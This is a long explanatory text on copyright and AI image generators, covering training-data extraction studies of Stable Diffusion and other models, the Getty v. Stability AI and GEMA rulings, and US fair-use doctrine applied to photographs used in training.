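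### A thousand patches and three fragments

Suppose a generator did build its pictures from pieces, and a court could trace each piece to its source. The first output is a lighthouse at dusk, 512 pixels square, made from 1,000 patches taken from 1,000 photographs. Each patch is about 16 pixels square. If the source photographs were the same size as the output, it contains 0.1 per cent of each. One patch shows orange sky and another shows wet rock, and none of the photographers could identify their own patch.

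Every photographer could prove copying in fact, which no real claimant has done for an output of this type, but they would almost certainly still lose on the output. An American court would compare the picture with each photograph separately and find that it took only an unnoticeable patch of colour. Under the method in *Temple Island*, a patch of sky is not a substantial part of the photograph it came from. A European court would find no recognisable creative element. The photographers could still sue over the downloads that made the patches available.

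The result could change even if no patch were larger. Suppose the patches together show a white kitchen chair in a shallow pool, to the left of a steeply rising tower with one glowing edge, which is the arrangement in the imagined photograph from the earlier example. If the generator took that arrangement from her photograph, the photographer has a claim even though every pixel came from other people's pictures, just as Rogers had a claim over a sculpture that contained no part of his print.

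The networks that Kamb and Ganguli measured use large neighbourhoods early in the process, when the layout forms, and small ones later. Many training images usually influence the layout because of the early noise. But if one image dominates, their theory suggests an output could follow its composition while taking textures from elsewhere.

The second output contains only three fragments, joined by plain sky and sea. One is the first photographer's chair in its pool, with the same reflection and angle to the horizon. Another is an old keeper's face from a portrait, half lit by a lantern held at his chin. The third is the lighthouse, from a straightforward postcard view. People who know the three photographs recognise each piece at once.

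All three photographers have separate claims, and it is no defence that most of the output is new. The portrait photographer's claim is probably the strongest, because the fragment carries the expression and lighting that made the portrait original. The claim over the chair is nearly as strong, because placing it in the pool was a deliberate choice. The postcard photographer's claim is harder, because viewers may recognise the lighthouse only from knowing the building, and the court has to filter that out. The rest is a plain view in flat light, which gets only thin protection, though a near-exact copy of a large part of it could still infringe.

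A defendant in the United States would then turn to fair use. If the user had chosen the three pieces to comment on how the tourist trade pictures the coast, *Blanch* would offer some support, subject to *Warhol*. If the user had typed "lighthouse keeper, evening" and sold the result as a stock picture, the use would have no such purpose, and the output would compete with the photographs it came from. The European defendant would have the same trouble with pastiche, because a buyer would see an attractive picture of a lighthouse and no sign of a dialogue with anyone else's work.

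## Experiments in extracting training images from Stable Diffusion

Since 2022, researchers have studied the copies of training images that Stable Diffusion sometimes produces. The cause of these copies is in dispute in *Andersen*. Near copies of whole photographs are rare, and most of the known ones are of pictures that appear many times in the training set. Copies of an object, a background or a layout are easier to find.

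### The search for near copies

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, described in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose list of training images is public, so they could check a suspected copy against the original.

The researchers expected a model to memorise an image more easily if the image appeared many times in the training set, so they searched the set for near-duplicates and selected the 350,000 most duplicated images. They used each image's caption as a prompt to generate 500 pictures, for a total of 175 million.

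A generator that starts from fresh noise normally makes a different picture each time. If at least ten of the 500 pictures came out nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared them with the training image. They measured the difference like this:

distance = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are matching colour values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02, and the researchers counted anything up to 0.15 as a near copy.

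The researchers recovered 94 training images by this measure. They also checked the thousand most suspicious outputs by eye and found another 13 copies that had missed the cut-off. (The paper gives the total as 109, but 94 and 13 make 107.) More than half of the recovered images were photographs of a recognisable person, and about 35 per cent carried a copyright notice that ruled out free reuse.

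The same method recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images from Imagen, a larger Google model. The researchers also tested images that were unlike anything else in the training set. Imagen reproduced three of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, so a model can memorise an image that isn't duplicated. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000, a difference the researchers attributed to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller training set.

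### Sofas and carpets

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues looked for partial copying. They counted an output as a replica if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that was identical to one in a training image apart from minor changes. They didn't count copied style, partly because copying a style isn't usually copyright infringement.

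Researchers gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from its training data and compared the results with 12 million training images. About 170 outputs, or 1.88 per cent, scored above 0.5 on SSCD, a learned measure of similarity, and the researchers saw a good deal of copying in these. Some outputs reused only a background. When a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the outputs included one particular sofa from the training set, whatever artwork the rest of the prompt described.

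All the copied material in these outputs came from training images other than the one whose caption was used as the prompt. A photographer who tests a generator only with her own captions could therefore miss copies of her photographs that appear in response to other captions.

The 1.88 per cent figure is probably too low for the prompts tested, because the researchers searched less than 0.6 per cent of the training data. But it may be too high for ordinary use, because captions from the training set sometimes contain phrases that the model associates with a particular image.

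A third type of copy includes more than a single sofa but less than a whole photograph. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that models reproduce templates, which are pictures that are identical except in one region. Online shops make many of these. A carpet seller may show the same furnished room with a different carpet each time, and the generator then reproduces the room with a carpet of some other colour.

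EVOX's car photographs fit this description rather well, because the studio and angle stay the same while the car changes. If EVOX could show that a generator had reproduced one of its photographs as a template, down to the position of the reflections, that would be much better evidence than a shared look.

### Duplicates and filters

*From Modes to Memories* (2026) tested the effect of duplication by training a small model on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, with 64 of them repeated between 2 and 800 times each. By my arithmetic, the repeated pictures made up about a fifth of the enlarged training set, yet 16,605 of the model's 50,000 outputs, about a third, were copies of them. On the paper's indicator of memorisation, pictures that appeared once scored about the same as pictures outside the training set (0.142 against 0.137), while those that appeared eight times or more scored above 1.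 *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) likewise describes a model memorising duplicated images while still making new pictures from the rest.

Whether a model copies a duplicated image also depends on the caption. Somepalli's later paper, *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (2023), found that repeating an image together with its caption encouraged copying, while repeating the image alone did not and sometimes reduced it. A press photograph that hundreds of sites publish with the same agency caption may therefore be more likely to be copied than one that hundreds of bloggers describe in their own words.

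Developers can remove duplicates before training, but how much this helps depends on the model and on what they count as a duplicate. When Carlini and colleagues removed about a tenth of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of images they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986. The effect was larger at a more realistic scale. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports a repeat of the Carlini search on two test models, one trained on data without exact duplicates and the other on data without near-duplicates as well. The second model produced about a fifth as many likely copies.

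Templates are harder to filter than exact copies, because two pictures of the same room with different carpets are not duplicates in the usual sense. Webster recovered 71 exact copies and 45 templates from the first version of Stable Diffusion. The developers of the second version had removed duplicates from its training data, and the paper's table lists four exact copies and 21 templates for that version, although its text says there were no exact copies. On either count, filtering removed nearly all the exact copies but only about half the templates.

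### Dataset size and training time

A model can also memorise pictures that appear only once in its training set, if the set is small and training lasts long enough. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces and recorded when copies began to appear.

The standard network's picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures it was trained on. Copying began at roughly 300 steps for each picture in the training set. With 1,000 pictures, a developer could stop between 100,000 and 300,000 steps and get good faces without copies. With 10,000 pictures, copying would not start until about three million steps. Below about 330 pictures, the model would begin to copy before it had learned to make good pictures.

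Bonnaire and colleagues found that a larger training set delayed memorisation even when they used every picture in every step, so the delay does not arise merely because each picture is used less often. They also found that larger networks began to memorise sooner. Their networks had at most 16 million weights, so the figure of 300 steps cannot be assumed to hold for Stable Diffusion, which has nearly a billion.

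Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, counted copies in 500 outputs from each of several small models trained on parts of CIFAR-10:

| Training pictures | Copies among 500 outputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 1,000, trained three times as long | 24 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

Training time also affects whether full-sized models reproduce their training images. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on a new set of images. After 8,192 steps, its outputs were about as varied as the images in the set, but after 262,144 steps it was reproducing some of those images.

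This should worry a photographer more than the results for general-purpose models. People often adapt a public generator by training it further on a small collection, perhaps a few hundred pictures by one person, and these experiments suggest that small collections and long training produce copies. To get a model that memorised images, *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) further trained SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, on 51 captioned pictures.

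### Results for newer generators

Much of the research published in 2026 still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, partly because researchers already know which images it has memorised. Majhi and Bagchi tested 61 of these images using prompts known to trigger them. For comparison, they measured how closely outputs from ordinary captions resembled the images those captions came from. They confirmed that the model typically reproduced 36 of the 61, using a method that should keep false alarms to about five per cent of the images it selects. Including images that the model copied only occasionally raised the number to about 46. But only 39 of the 1,826 outputs, or 2.1 per cent, were pixel-level copies. Most of the others that resembled a known image repeated its layout.

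Stable Diffusion 3 appears to copy its training images less than earlier versions did. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested it with 500 prompts that had exposed copying in those versions, and only 39 gave a similarity score above 0.3, which is a low threshold. But researchers had collected those prompts from the older models, so the test could easily miss whatever the new one has memorised. *Steering Away from Memorization* notes that even for SDXL there are few verified pairs of prompts and memorised images. None of these studies gives a rate of copying for the closed commercial generators that most people now use.

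### One image in 3,300

Carlini and colleagues recovered 107 of the 350,000 images they tested, which is 0.03 per cent, or about one in 3,300. People sometimes quote this figure as the share of all training images that a model memorises. For example, a United Nations University article says the researchers found memorisation of "approximately 0.03% of image data".

The 0.03 per cent figure applies to the 350,000 most duplicated images in a training set of 160 million by the paper's count, or about two billion by the developer's. An average photograph, which might appear once or twice, probably has a much smaller chance of being reproduced. Even for the duplicated images, the figure is a minimum, because the search could find only near copies of the whole picture that turned up at least ten times in 500 attempts.

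Other experiments give very different rates because they divide by different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers tested | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated images | 107 recovered | 0.03% |
| Carlini and colleagues, Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated images | 23 recovered | 2.3% |
| Carlini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images, using a million outputs | 1,280 recovered | 2.6% |
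| Somepalli and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 9,000 outputs | About 170 above 0.5 similarity | 1.9% |
| Majhi and Bagchi, Stable Diffusion | 61 images already known as memorised | 36 confirmed | 59% |

The table's figures of 0.03 and 59 per cent both accurately describe Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a lawyer could cite whichever suits the client. Neither is the chance that the model has memorised a particular photograph, which varies a great deal from one picture to another. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues recovered 1,280 images from diffusion models and 361 from an older type of generator, and 244 images were in both groups. If all pictures were equally easy to memorise, the overlap would have been about ten.

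### Why a similarity score can disagree with a judge

Pixel distance gives equal weight to every part of a picture. Suppose a generator reproduces the imagined photograph of the lighthouse and the white chair exactly, except that the sky, which fills half the frame, is darker by 0.3. The distance is √(0.5 × 0.3²), or about 0.21, so the output doesn't count as a near copy. Suppose instead that the sky matches but the chair, which covers two per cent of the frame, is missing, and the pixels there differ by 0.5. The distance is √(0.02 × 0.5²), or about 0.07, well within the limit. Both outputs would probably infringe, but a judge would surely consider the missing chair the more important difference.

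A slight shift or crop can also change most of the pixels in a detailed picture, and Webster shows obvious copies that the measure missed for this reason. With plain pictures, the measure produces false matches. When Carlini and colleagues applied a very strict limit of 0.05 to CIFAR-10, nearly all the matches were unrelated pictures of blue skies or green landscapes.

Many researchers now use a relative test instead. They count an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. An image of plain blue sky correctly fails this test because many training images are about equally close to it. But if the training set contains two copies of a photograph, a nearly perfect reproduction also fails, because the nearest and second-nearest images are equally close. Unless researchers remove duplicates first, the test can miss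 reproductions of duplicated photographs, which are the ones a model is most likely to memorise.

Learned scores such as SSCD are less affected by crops and changes of colour. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar two lists are. A score for the whole picture can still miss a collage. Somepalli and colleagues explain that an output combining a car from one photograph with a tree from another can't be very close to both, because the photographs are not close to each other. They therefore divided the lists into chunks and used the best match between chunks.

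A learned score can also rise because two pictures show the same thing. Majhi and Bagchi tried a test that asked whether an output was closer to the image its caption came from than to random images. It flagged 596 of 2,365 images that they had chosen because the model had not memorised them. The outputs resembled these images because the captions described them. If a photographer types "white chair in a pool below a lighthouse" and gets a high score, the description may likewise explain it. Researchers don't agree on a cut-off either, and the studies discussed here use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for different purposes.

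*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes basing the cut-off on how closely human works in the same style resemble one another. Such a cut-off is more informative than a fixed number, but it doesn't show a court whether the resemblance lies in the subject or in the photographer's choices. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) acknowledges that the legal tests are hard to automate and that researchers choose their measures partly for convenience.

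Similarity scores can rate a clearer copy as less similar to the original. *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* (2024) compared generated pictures with five real images of Spider-Man. In the examples it shows, the pictures that copied the character more clearly were further from the real ones, both in pixel distance and on a learned measure. The paper relied on human evaluators instead. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) also relied on human evaluators, and adds that AI models used as judges report infringement where there is none.

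### What a search can prove

If a generator reproduces a photograph almost exactly from a text prompt, the photographer has evidence of both access and copying in fact, even without the company's training list, because coincidence can't plausibly explain the match. Webster recovered several known training images from Midjourney's fourth version, although Midjourney had not disclosed what it trained on. The photographer would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a user who uploaded the picture as part of the prompt. A near copy usually settles substantial similarity too, since it takes nearly all the protected expression, but it doesn't settle fair use or whether the model itself is a copy.

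A failed search proves much less than a successful one. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, the researchers searched for 350,000 images that were all in the training set and failed to recover 349,893 of them. A court might start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a photograph was used in training. If a photograph in the training set has a 0.03 per cent chance of recovery, a failed search lowers the probability that it was used to 49.99 per cent.

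The result also depends on the number of outputs searched. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) found no copies in up to 10,000 outputs from each of its models. By a standard statistical rule, zero in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, or 300 in a million. Carlini and colleagues recovered 301 different training images from a million outputs of one published CIFAR-10 model. If each of those images appeared only once, 10,000 outputs would contain about three copies on average, and 1,000 would most likely contain none.

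Small changes to a prompt can also hide a copy. When Majhi and Bagchi inserted four random words or word fragments into each prompt, they could confirm only 11 images, down from 36. A company can use similar methods to suppress copies in its public service, but *You Don't Need All That Attention* points out that this leaves the memorised information in the weights, where someone with access to the model could still recover it. A photographer who finds no copies through a company's website may therefore have learned little about the model, because the service's filters could have suppressed them.

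A model may retain some of a photographer's protected expression even if a search finds no near copies. Carlini and colleagues' method would not have counted a new picture containing a sofa copied from a training photograph, and it could miss an output that repeated a photograph's layout in different colours. Under *Temple Island* or the European test, either output might infringe if the copied part was sufficiently original.

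A photographer has one advantage over researchers who search blindly, because she already has the picture. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier searches needed help such as known captions, access to the training set or heavy filtering. With access to the model, she could cover half of her photograph and have the model fill in the rest. Carlini and colleagues tried this on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 5,000 attempts for each, using both models that had trained on the picture and models that had not. The best results were clearly closer to the original when the model had trained on it. The photographer would need a similar comparison, since any good generator can guess the missing half of a lighthouse even if it never trained on her photograph.

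## Getty Images v. Stability AI: whether the model itself is an infringing copy

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. Little of the copyright case remained by the time Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion held no copies of its photographs, but argued that the model was still an "infringing copy" because Stability could not have made it without copying them. The judge rejected that argument, and the Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, a photographer may have a claim against an imported model even if nobody can extract her picture from it.

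### The claims Getty gave up

Getty abandoned its claims over training and outputs in June 2025, shortly before closing arguments, citing "the impact of oral evidence" in a letter. It had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability said it had used Amazon's computers abroad. Stability had also blocked the disputed prompts, which gave Getty most of what a court could order over the outputs.

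That left secondary infringement, which Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes as aimed at downstream dealings with infringing goods. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company infringes if it imports or distributes an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. A typical defendant is a trader who imports pirated discs. British copyright law may not apply to the factory that pressed the discs, so section 27 of the Act treats an imported article as an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement".

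Getty applied this wording to the model weights. Training had involved copying its photographs, which would have infringed copyright if done in Britain. Getty concluded that the weights, as the product of that training, became an infringing copy when someone downloaded them in Britain, just as a pirated disc does when it is imported.

### Whether a file can be an article

Stability replied that an "article" has to be a physical object. No physical copy of Stable Diffusion is shipped to Britain, and Stability argued that a company can't import or possess pure information.

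The judge rejected this argument. She said the meaning of "article" depends on its context, which in this Act is copying, and copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". When Parliament passed the Act in 1988, electronic storage meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but judges normally read a statute in the light of later technology. She therefore held that a copy in cloud storage could be an article. Otherwise a dealer could avoid liability by sending pirated files over the internet instead of posting them on a disc.

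This part of the ruling could help copyright owners in other cases, since a company can't avoid the import rules simply because its model is downloaded.

### Why the weights were not an infringing copy

Getty still had to show that the weights were an infringing copy, and both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about modified PlayStations. When someone played a copied game, a memory chip in the console stored a little of the game's data for a fraction of a second. The judge held that the chip was an infringing copy only while it stored that data.

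Getty emphasised his remark that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made". If only the manner of making matters, the article need not retain a copy. Joanna Smith accepted that an article could contain a copy only very briefly, as the chip had. But according to the High Court judgment, the model's weights never contained a copy and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" in training.

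The closest equivalent to the PlayStation chip is the memory of the processors used in training, which held temporary copies of the photographs. But that memory stayed in a data centre abroad, and users in Britain downloaded only the weights.

The judge also held that "making" something intangible means producing the final record, which here is the file that enters the country. Getty had treated the whole of training as the making of the weights. Under the judge's reading, the question is whether producing a file of finished weights in Britain would infringe, and it would not if the file contains no photograph.

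The judge also made findings of fact in case a higher court disagrees. People in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion's second version and the later SDXL many times, perhaps millions, and she held that these downloads would count as imports. Using the model through Stability's website would not, because the weights stay on a server abroad and only the picture reaches the user. She also found that Stability was not responsible for the main public release of the first version, which came from the web pages of a German university group.

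These findings limit what Getty can gain from the appeal. Popple and Acton (2026) point out that Stability could avoid liability by offering only the web-based version. Many commercial generators already work that way, so a victory for Getty would mainly affect companies that let people download model weights.

### The arguments on appeal

On 16 December 2025, Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in a short High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She described the issue as a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The Court of Appeal heard the appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and had not published a judgment by early December. Popple and Acton say its decisions usually follow within a month or two of a hearing.

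Getty's best argument is the wording of section 27, which defines an infringing copy by how it was made and never states that the finished article must contain a copy. Parliament can define a phrase more broadly than its ordinary meaning, and Getty says the judge added that requirement herself. Getty also attacks her distinction between training the weights and producing the final file, since it is hard to see how anyone makes a model except by training it. Finally, Getty argues that the import rules fail in their purpose if a company can do abroad what it may not do in Britain and then bring in the result.

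Stability argued at trial that an infringing copy must, at least briefly, be a copy. The Act defines copying as reproducing a work in a material form, and Stability said that "copy" in "infringing copy" must keep some of that meaning. It called Getty's reading "exorbitant". Popple and Acton also expected Stability to renew its argument that an article must be tangible. Getty could then lose on that ground instead.

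An ordinary product illustrates Stability's objection. Suppose an engineer abroad photocopies an entire textbook without permission and uses the photocopy to design a kettle. The photocopying would have infringed copyright if done in Britain, and it was part of the process that led to the kettle. If that were enough to make a product an infringing copy, a shop that knowingly imported the kettle would be dealing in an infringing copy of the textbook.

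Getty could answer that the engineer only consulted the book, whereas the photographs directly changed the weights. That difference is real, but the wording of section 27 gives no obvious basis for distinguishing the two cases. The judge's reading avoids this problem and fits the ordinary meaning of "copy", so it seems better. It leaves the gap that Getty complains about, but Parliament may be better placed than a court to close it.

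### The Munich rulings on memorised songs

A week after the English judgment, a German court reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had returned in response to simple prompts. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were reproduced in the model itself as well as in its answers. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence, and that it made no difference that the model held them only as probability values.

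The same court went further in 2026 in *GEMA v. Suno*, a case about a music generator and six sample compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, the model, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3, which discards some detail to save space but is still a copy.

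The comparison works well for a memorised song, since a copy doesn't have to be perfect or stored in one place, but it doesn't show that a model contains everything it was trained on. Software gets the same picture every time it opens a JPEG, whereas a model may return a memorised work only for certain prompts and may never return most of its training data.

The Munich and English courts mostly dealt with different evidence, although the Freelance says the Munich court "directly contradicted" the English one. In Munich, GEMA showed that the model reproduced the songs. In London, the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near copies of some training images, but Getty presented no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's own pictures, so the judge did not need to decide whether a memorised photograph is a copy.

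The judge's reasoning suggests that a model that had memorised a photograph might well be an infringing copy, because she accepted that such a copy can be electronic, intangible and very short-lived. A court would still have to decide whether holding the photograph as numbers spread across its weights counts as "storing" it. The Munich court has accepted a similar argument about songs, and Judge Orrick let the artists in *Andersen* pursue one about images, but no English court has ruled on the question. The appeal won't resolve it, because Getty did not raise it at trial.

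Getty may have avoided the argument because proving memorisation picture by picture would probably have covered only a small number of photographs, and it was suing over millions. GEMA also had an easier task, because a lyric of 1,500 characters takes up about 1.5 kilobytes, compared with perhaps 50 for a small compressed photograph, and a hit song's words appear on many websites.

The courts differed in how they dealt with training abroad. The Munich court was willing to apply American law to Suno's training in the United States. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011) that English judges can also hear claims under foreign copyright law. But Getty brought its American claims in the United States, so the London court had only British law to apply.

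### A photograph nobody can recover

Suppose Stable Diffusion was trained on the photograph of the lighthouse and the white chair, but no prompt has ever produced anything close to it. The photographer can prove the training because the company admits it. Whether she has a claim against the model depends on which argument a court accepts:

| Argument | Photograph the model can reproduce | Photograph nobody has recovered |
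|---|---|---|
| High Court in *Getty* | Possibly an infringing copy; undecided | Not an infringing copy unless she proves the model has stored it |
| Munich court in the *GEMA* cases | The model contains a reproduction | No reproduction proved |
| Getty on appeal | The imported model is an infringing copy | The imported model is an infringing copy |

Getty's argument is ambitious because, as the second column shows, the photographer would no longer need evidence that the model retained her picture, which both courts' approaches require. A search that found no copy in the model would therefore be irrelevant. She would need to show only that making the model in Britain would have involved infringing her copyright, and that the importer or distributor had reason to know this.

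A model may have memorised a photograph even if a search fails to recover it, as the extraction experiments show. But in Munich, the photographer would have to prove memorisation, which the court inferred from song lyrics that the model reproduced. Without a recovered copy, she would need other evidence from inside the model, which is difficult to obtain and might not convince a judge.

Her claim would be stronger if the model returned part of the photograph, such as the chair with its reflection in the pool. A German court following the Munich reasoning might then find that the model contains that part. She would still have to show that the part expresses her own creative choices, so the claim would probably not cover the lighthouse or the evening sky.

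Even if Getty's argument succeeded, the copying in the imaginary British training run would still have to be unlawful, so a defence that covered training in Britain would also defeat the import claim. The claimant would also have to prove that she owned the copyright. Getty failed to prove this for two photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Brisbane, because it couldn't show that the photographer had worked for the Getty company it named as his employer.

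### What a watermark proves

Getty had unusually good evidence that Stable Diffusion was trained on its pictures. Getty's website puts a translucent grey banner with the Getty Images or iStock name across each preview picture, and only customers who buy a licence get a version without it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put a similar banner on the pictures they generated. One user who asked for a Japanese temple garden complained that half the results had something like Getty's grey stamp on them.

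The expert witnesses for both sides agreed on how a model can produce a Getty watermark on an otherwise new image. A model trained many times on one watermarked photograph tends to memorise the whole photograph. If the same watermark appears on many different photographs, it is the only part that stays the same, and the model can learn it separately from the pictures underneath. A Getty watermark on an otherwise new image therefore suggests that the training set contained a varied collection of watermarked pictures.

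The judge accepted the watermarks as evidence that Stability knew, or had reason to know, what was in its training data. She reasoned that the model could not have produced the marks unless it had been trained on watermarked pictures. Internal messages from June 2022, two months before the public release, also supported this conclusion, because in them Stability's staff discussed how to get "watermarks out of the dataset".

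But the watermark is not part of any photographer's composition or lighting, so an output can reproduce it almost perfectly without copying any protected part of the photographs the model learned it from. The watermark also doesn't identify those photographs. A photographer whose pictures are on Getty's site can point to it as evidence that Stability used Getty pictures, but she needs other evidence to show that it used hers.

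A missing watermark is weak evidence that a model was not trained on Getty's photographs, because a developer can remove the watermarked previews and still train on clean copies from a newspaper's website. The judge found no evidence that ordinary users in Britain had produced a watermark with SDXL, and she inferred that Stability had filtered the training data effectively. Yet Stability did not dispute that sample photographs from Getty had been used to train SDXL.

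The watermarks also gave Getty its only victory in the case, under trade mark law, which protects names and logos that identify a product's supplier. Getty had to prove that at least one real user in Britain had seen such a watermark. The judge found that this had probably happened with the first two versions of Stable Diffusion, and held that some iStock watermarks generated by the first version and a Getty watermark generated by the second infringed Getty's trade marks. She relied on a few example images and could not tell how many others were like them, so she called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

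Stability had more than 243 million images made by users of its website, and Getty might have been able to use them to show a larger problem. Stability's lawyers said that transferring the images would take 472 hours and that storing them would be expensive. Getty did not insist on receiving them, and the judge said it could not now complain about the gap in its evidence. Popple and Acton report that Getty had to pay 69.4 per cent of Stability's legal costs, including almost £4.4 million on account.

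### Getty's American suit

Getty sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023 and moved the case to the federal court in San Francisco in August 2025. It alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million of its photographs. In Getty's London case, Stability admitted that about 12.3 million of Getty's pictures and videos appear in the LAION-2B-en dataset. The judge there declined to decide how many of them Stability had used, because filters may have removed some before training.

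In the United States, Getty can sue directly over copies made there for training, so it doesn't need the import argument. Most of the suit survived Judge Trina Thompson's ruling of April 2026, although Getty still has to prove its allegations. The claim over false copyright information failed because Getty had not alleged the required intent. In London, Joanna Smith had similarly found no basis for inferring that Stability wanted the watermarks to appear.

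Stability cannot tell the American court that the English court cleared its training or its outputs. When the judge, Joanna Smith, formally dismissed Getty's claims about them in December 2025, she required the order to record that Getty had pursued those claims until closing submissions and then abandoned them. She did not want anyone to suggest later, "whether in the UK or elsewhere", that the court had ruled on them.

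## Whether copying photographs for training is lawful: Warhol, Kadrey and Kneschke

When no output is similar enough to infringe, a photographer's best remaining claim is usually over the copies the developer made for training. Those copies are complete, so the photographer doesn't have to show similarity in selection and arrangement or overall feel, and wins unless a defence or exception applies. In the United States, that defence is fair use. The European Union instead has exceptions for text and data mining, which a German photographer has tested in court.

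### The four fair use factors

Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a court has to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones
3. how much of the work the defendant used, compared with the whole
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

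The court weighs these factors together, and the defendant has to prove the defence. In a dispute over training, the second factor usually helps the photographer a little, because most photographs involve creative choices. The third may not help her even when the defendant copied the whole photograph, because courts allow this if a legitimate purpose requires it. The parties therefore argue mostly about the first and fourth.

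### Warhol and the purpose of a particular use

The Supreme Court's latest major decision on the first factor concerned a portrait made from a photograph. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use the picture once, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol, who also made fifteen other works from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of these, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue, but did not pay or credit Goldsmith.

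In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Court considered only the first fair use factor and only the 2016 licence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that the photograph and *Orange Prince* had substantially the same purpose, since both were portraits of Prince for magazines to print with stories about him. The Foundation argued that Warhol had given the picture a new meaning by turning a vulnerable man into an icon. Sotomayor answered that new meaning isn't enough by itself, because most film adaptations add new meaning and still need the novelist's permission. The Foundation also needed a reason for borrowing Goldsmith's photograph in particular. The Court expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had made the works lawfully.

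Using the same picture can therefore be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a training case depends heavily on which use the judge examines. A developer will argue that it copied the lighthouse photograph to adjust a model's weights, which is nothing like what photographers do with pictures. The photographer will argue that the developer copied it to supply lighthouse pictures to magazines that would otherwise have paid for hers. *Warhol* supports her to some extent, because Sotomayor looked at what the customer was buying. But the Foundation had licensed a recognisable version of Goldsmith's portrait, whereas most generated lighthouses are not recognisable versions of anyone's photograph.

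Developers have better support in an older Ninth Circuit case, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade had copied Sega's game programs in full to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court held that this intermediate copying was fair because Accolade wanted only the unprotected functional parts and had no other way to get them. A developer can argue that it also copies photographs to learn things nobody owns, such as how the sky looks at dusk. The comparison is imperfect because a generator also learns from the photographers' creative choices, and a developer could get many of the photographs by paying for them.

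### Bartz and the schoolchildren

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025, both in cases about books and language models. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, notes that neither group of authors claimed that the models' outputs were substantially similar to their books. The judges therefore had to decide whether training is fair use when the outputs contain nothing recognisable from the copied works. Most photographers are in the same position as these authors.

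In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the use of books for training "quintessentially transformative", as quoted by the law firm Husch Blackwell. He compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer and studies books to write something different. The authors complained that the model would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to competing works. He said the Copyright Act doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. He added that the case would have been different if users had received infringing outputs.

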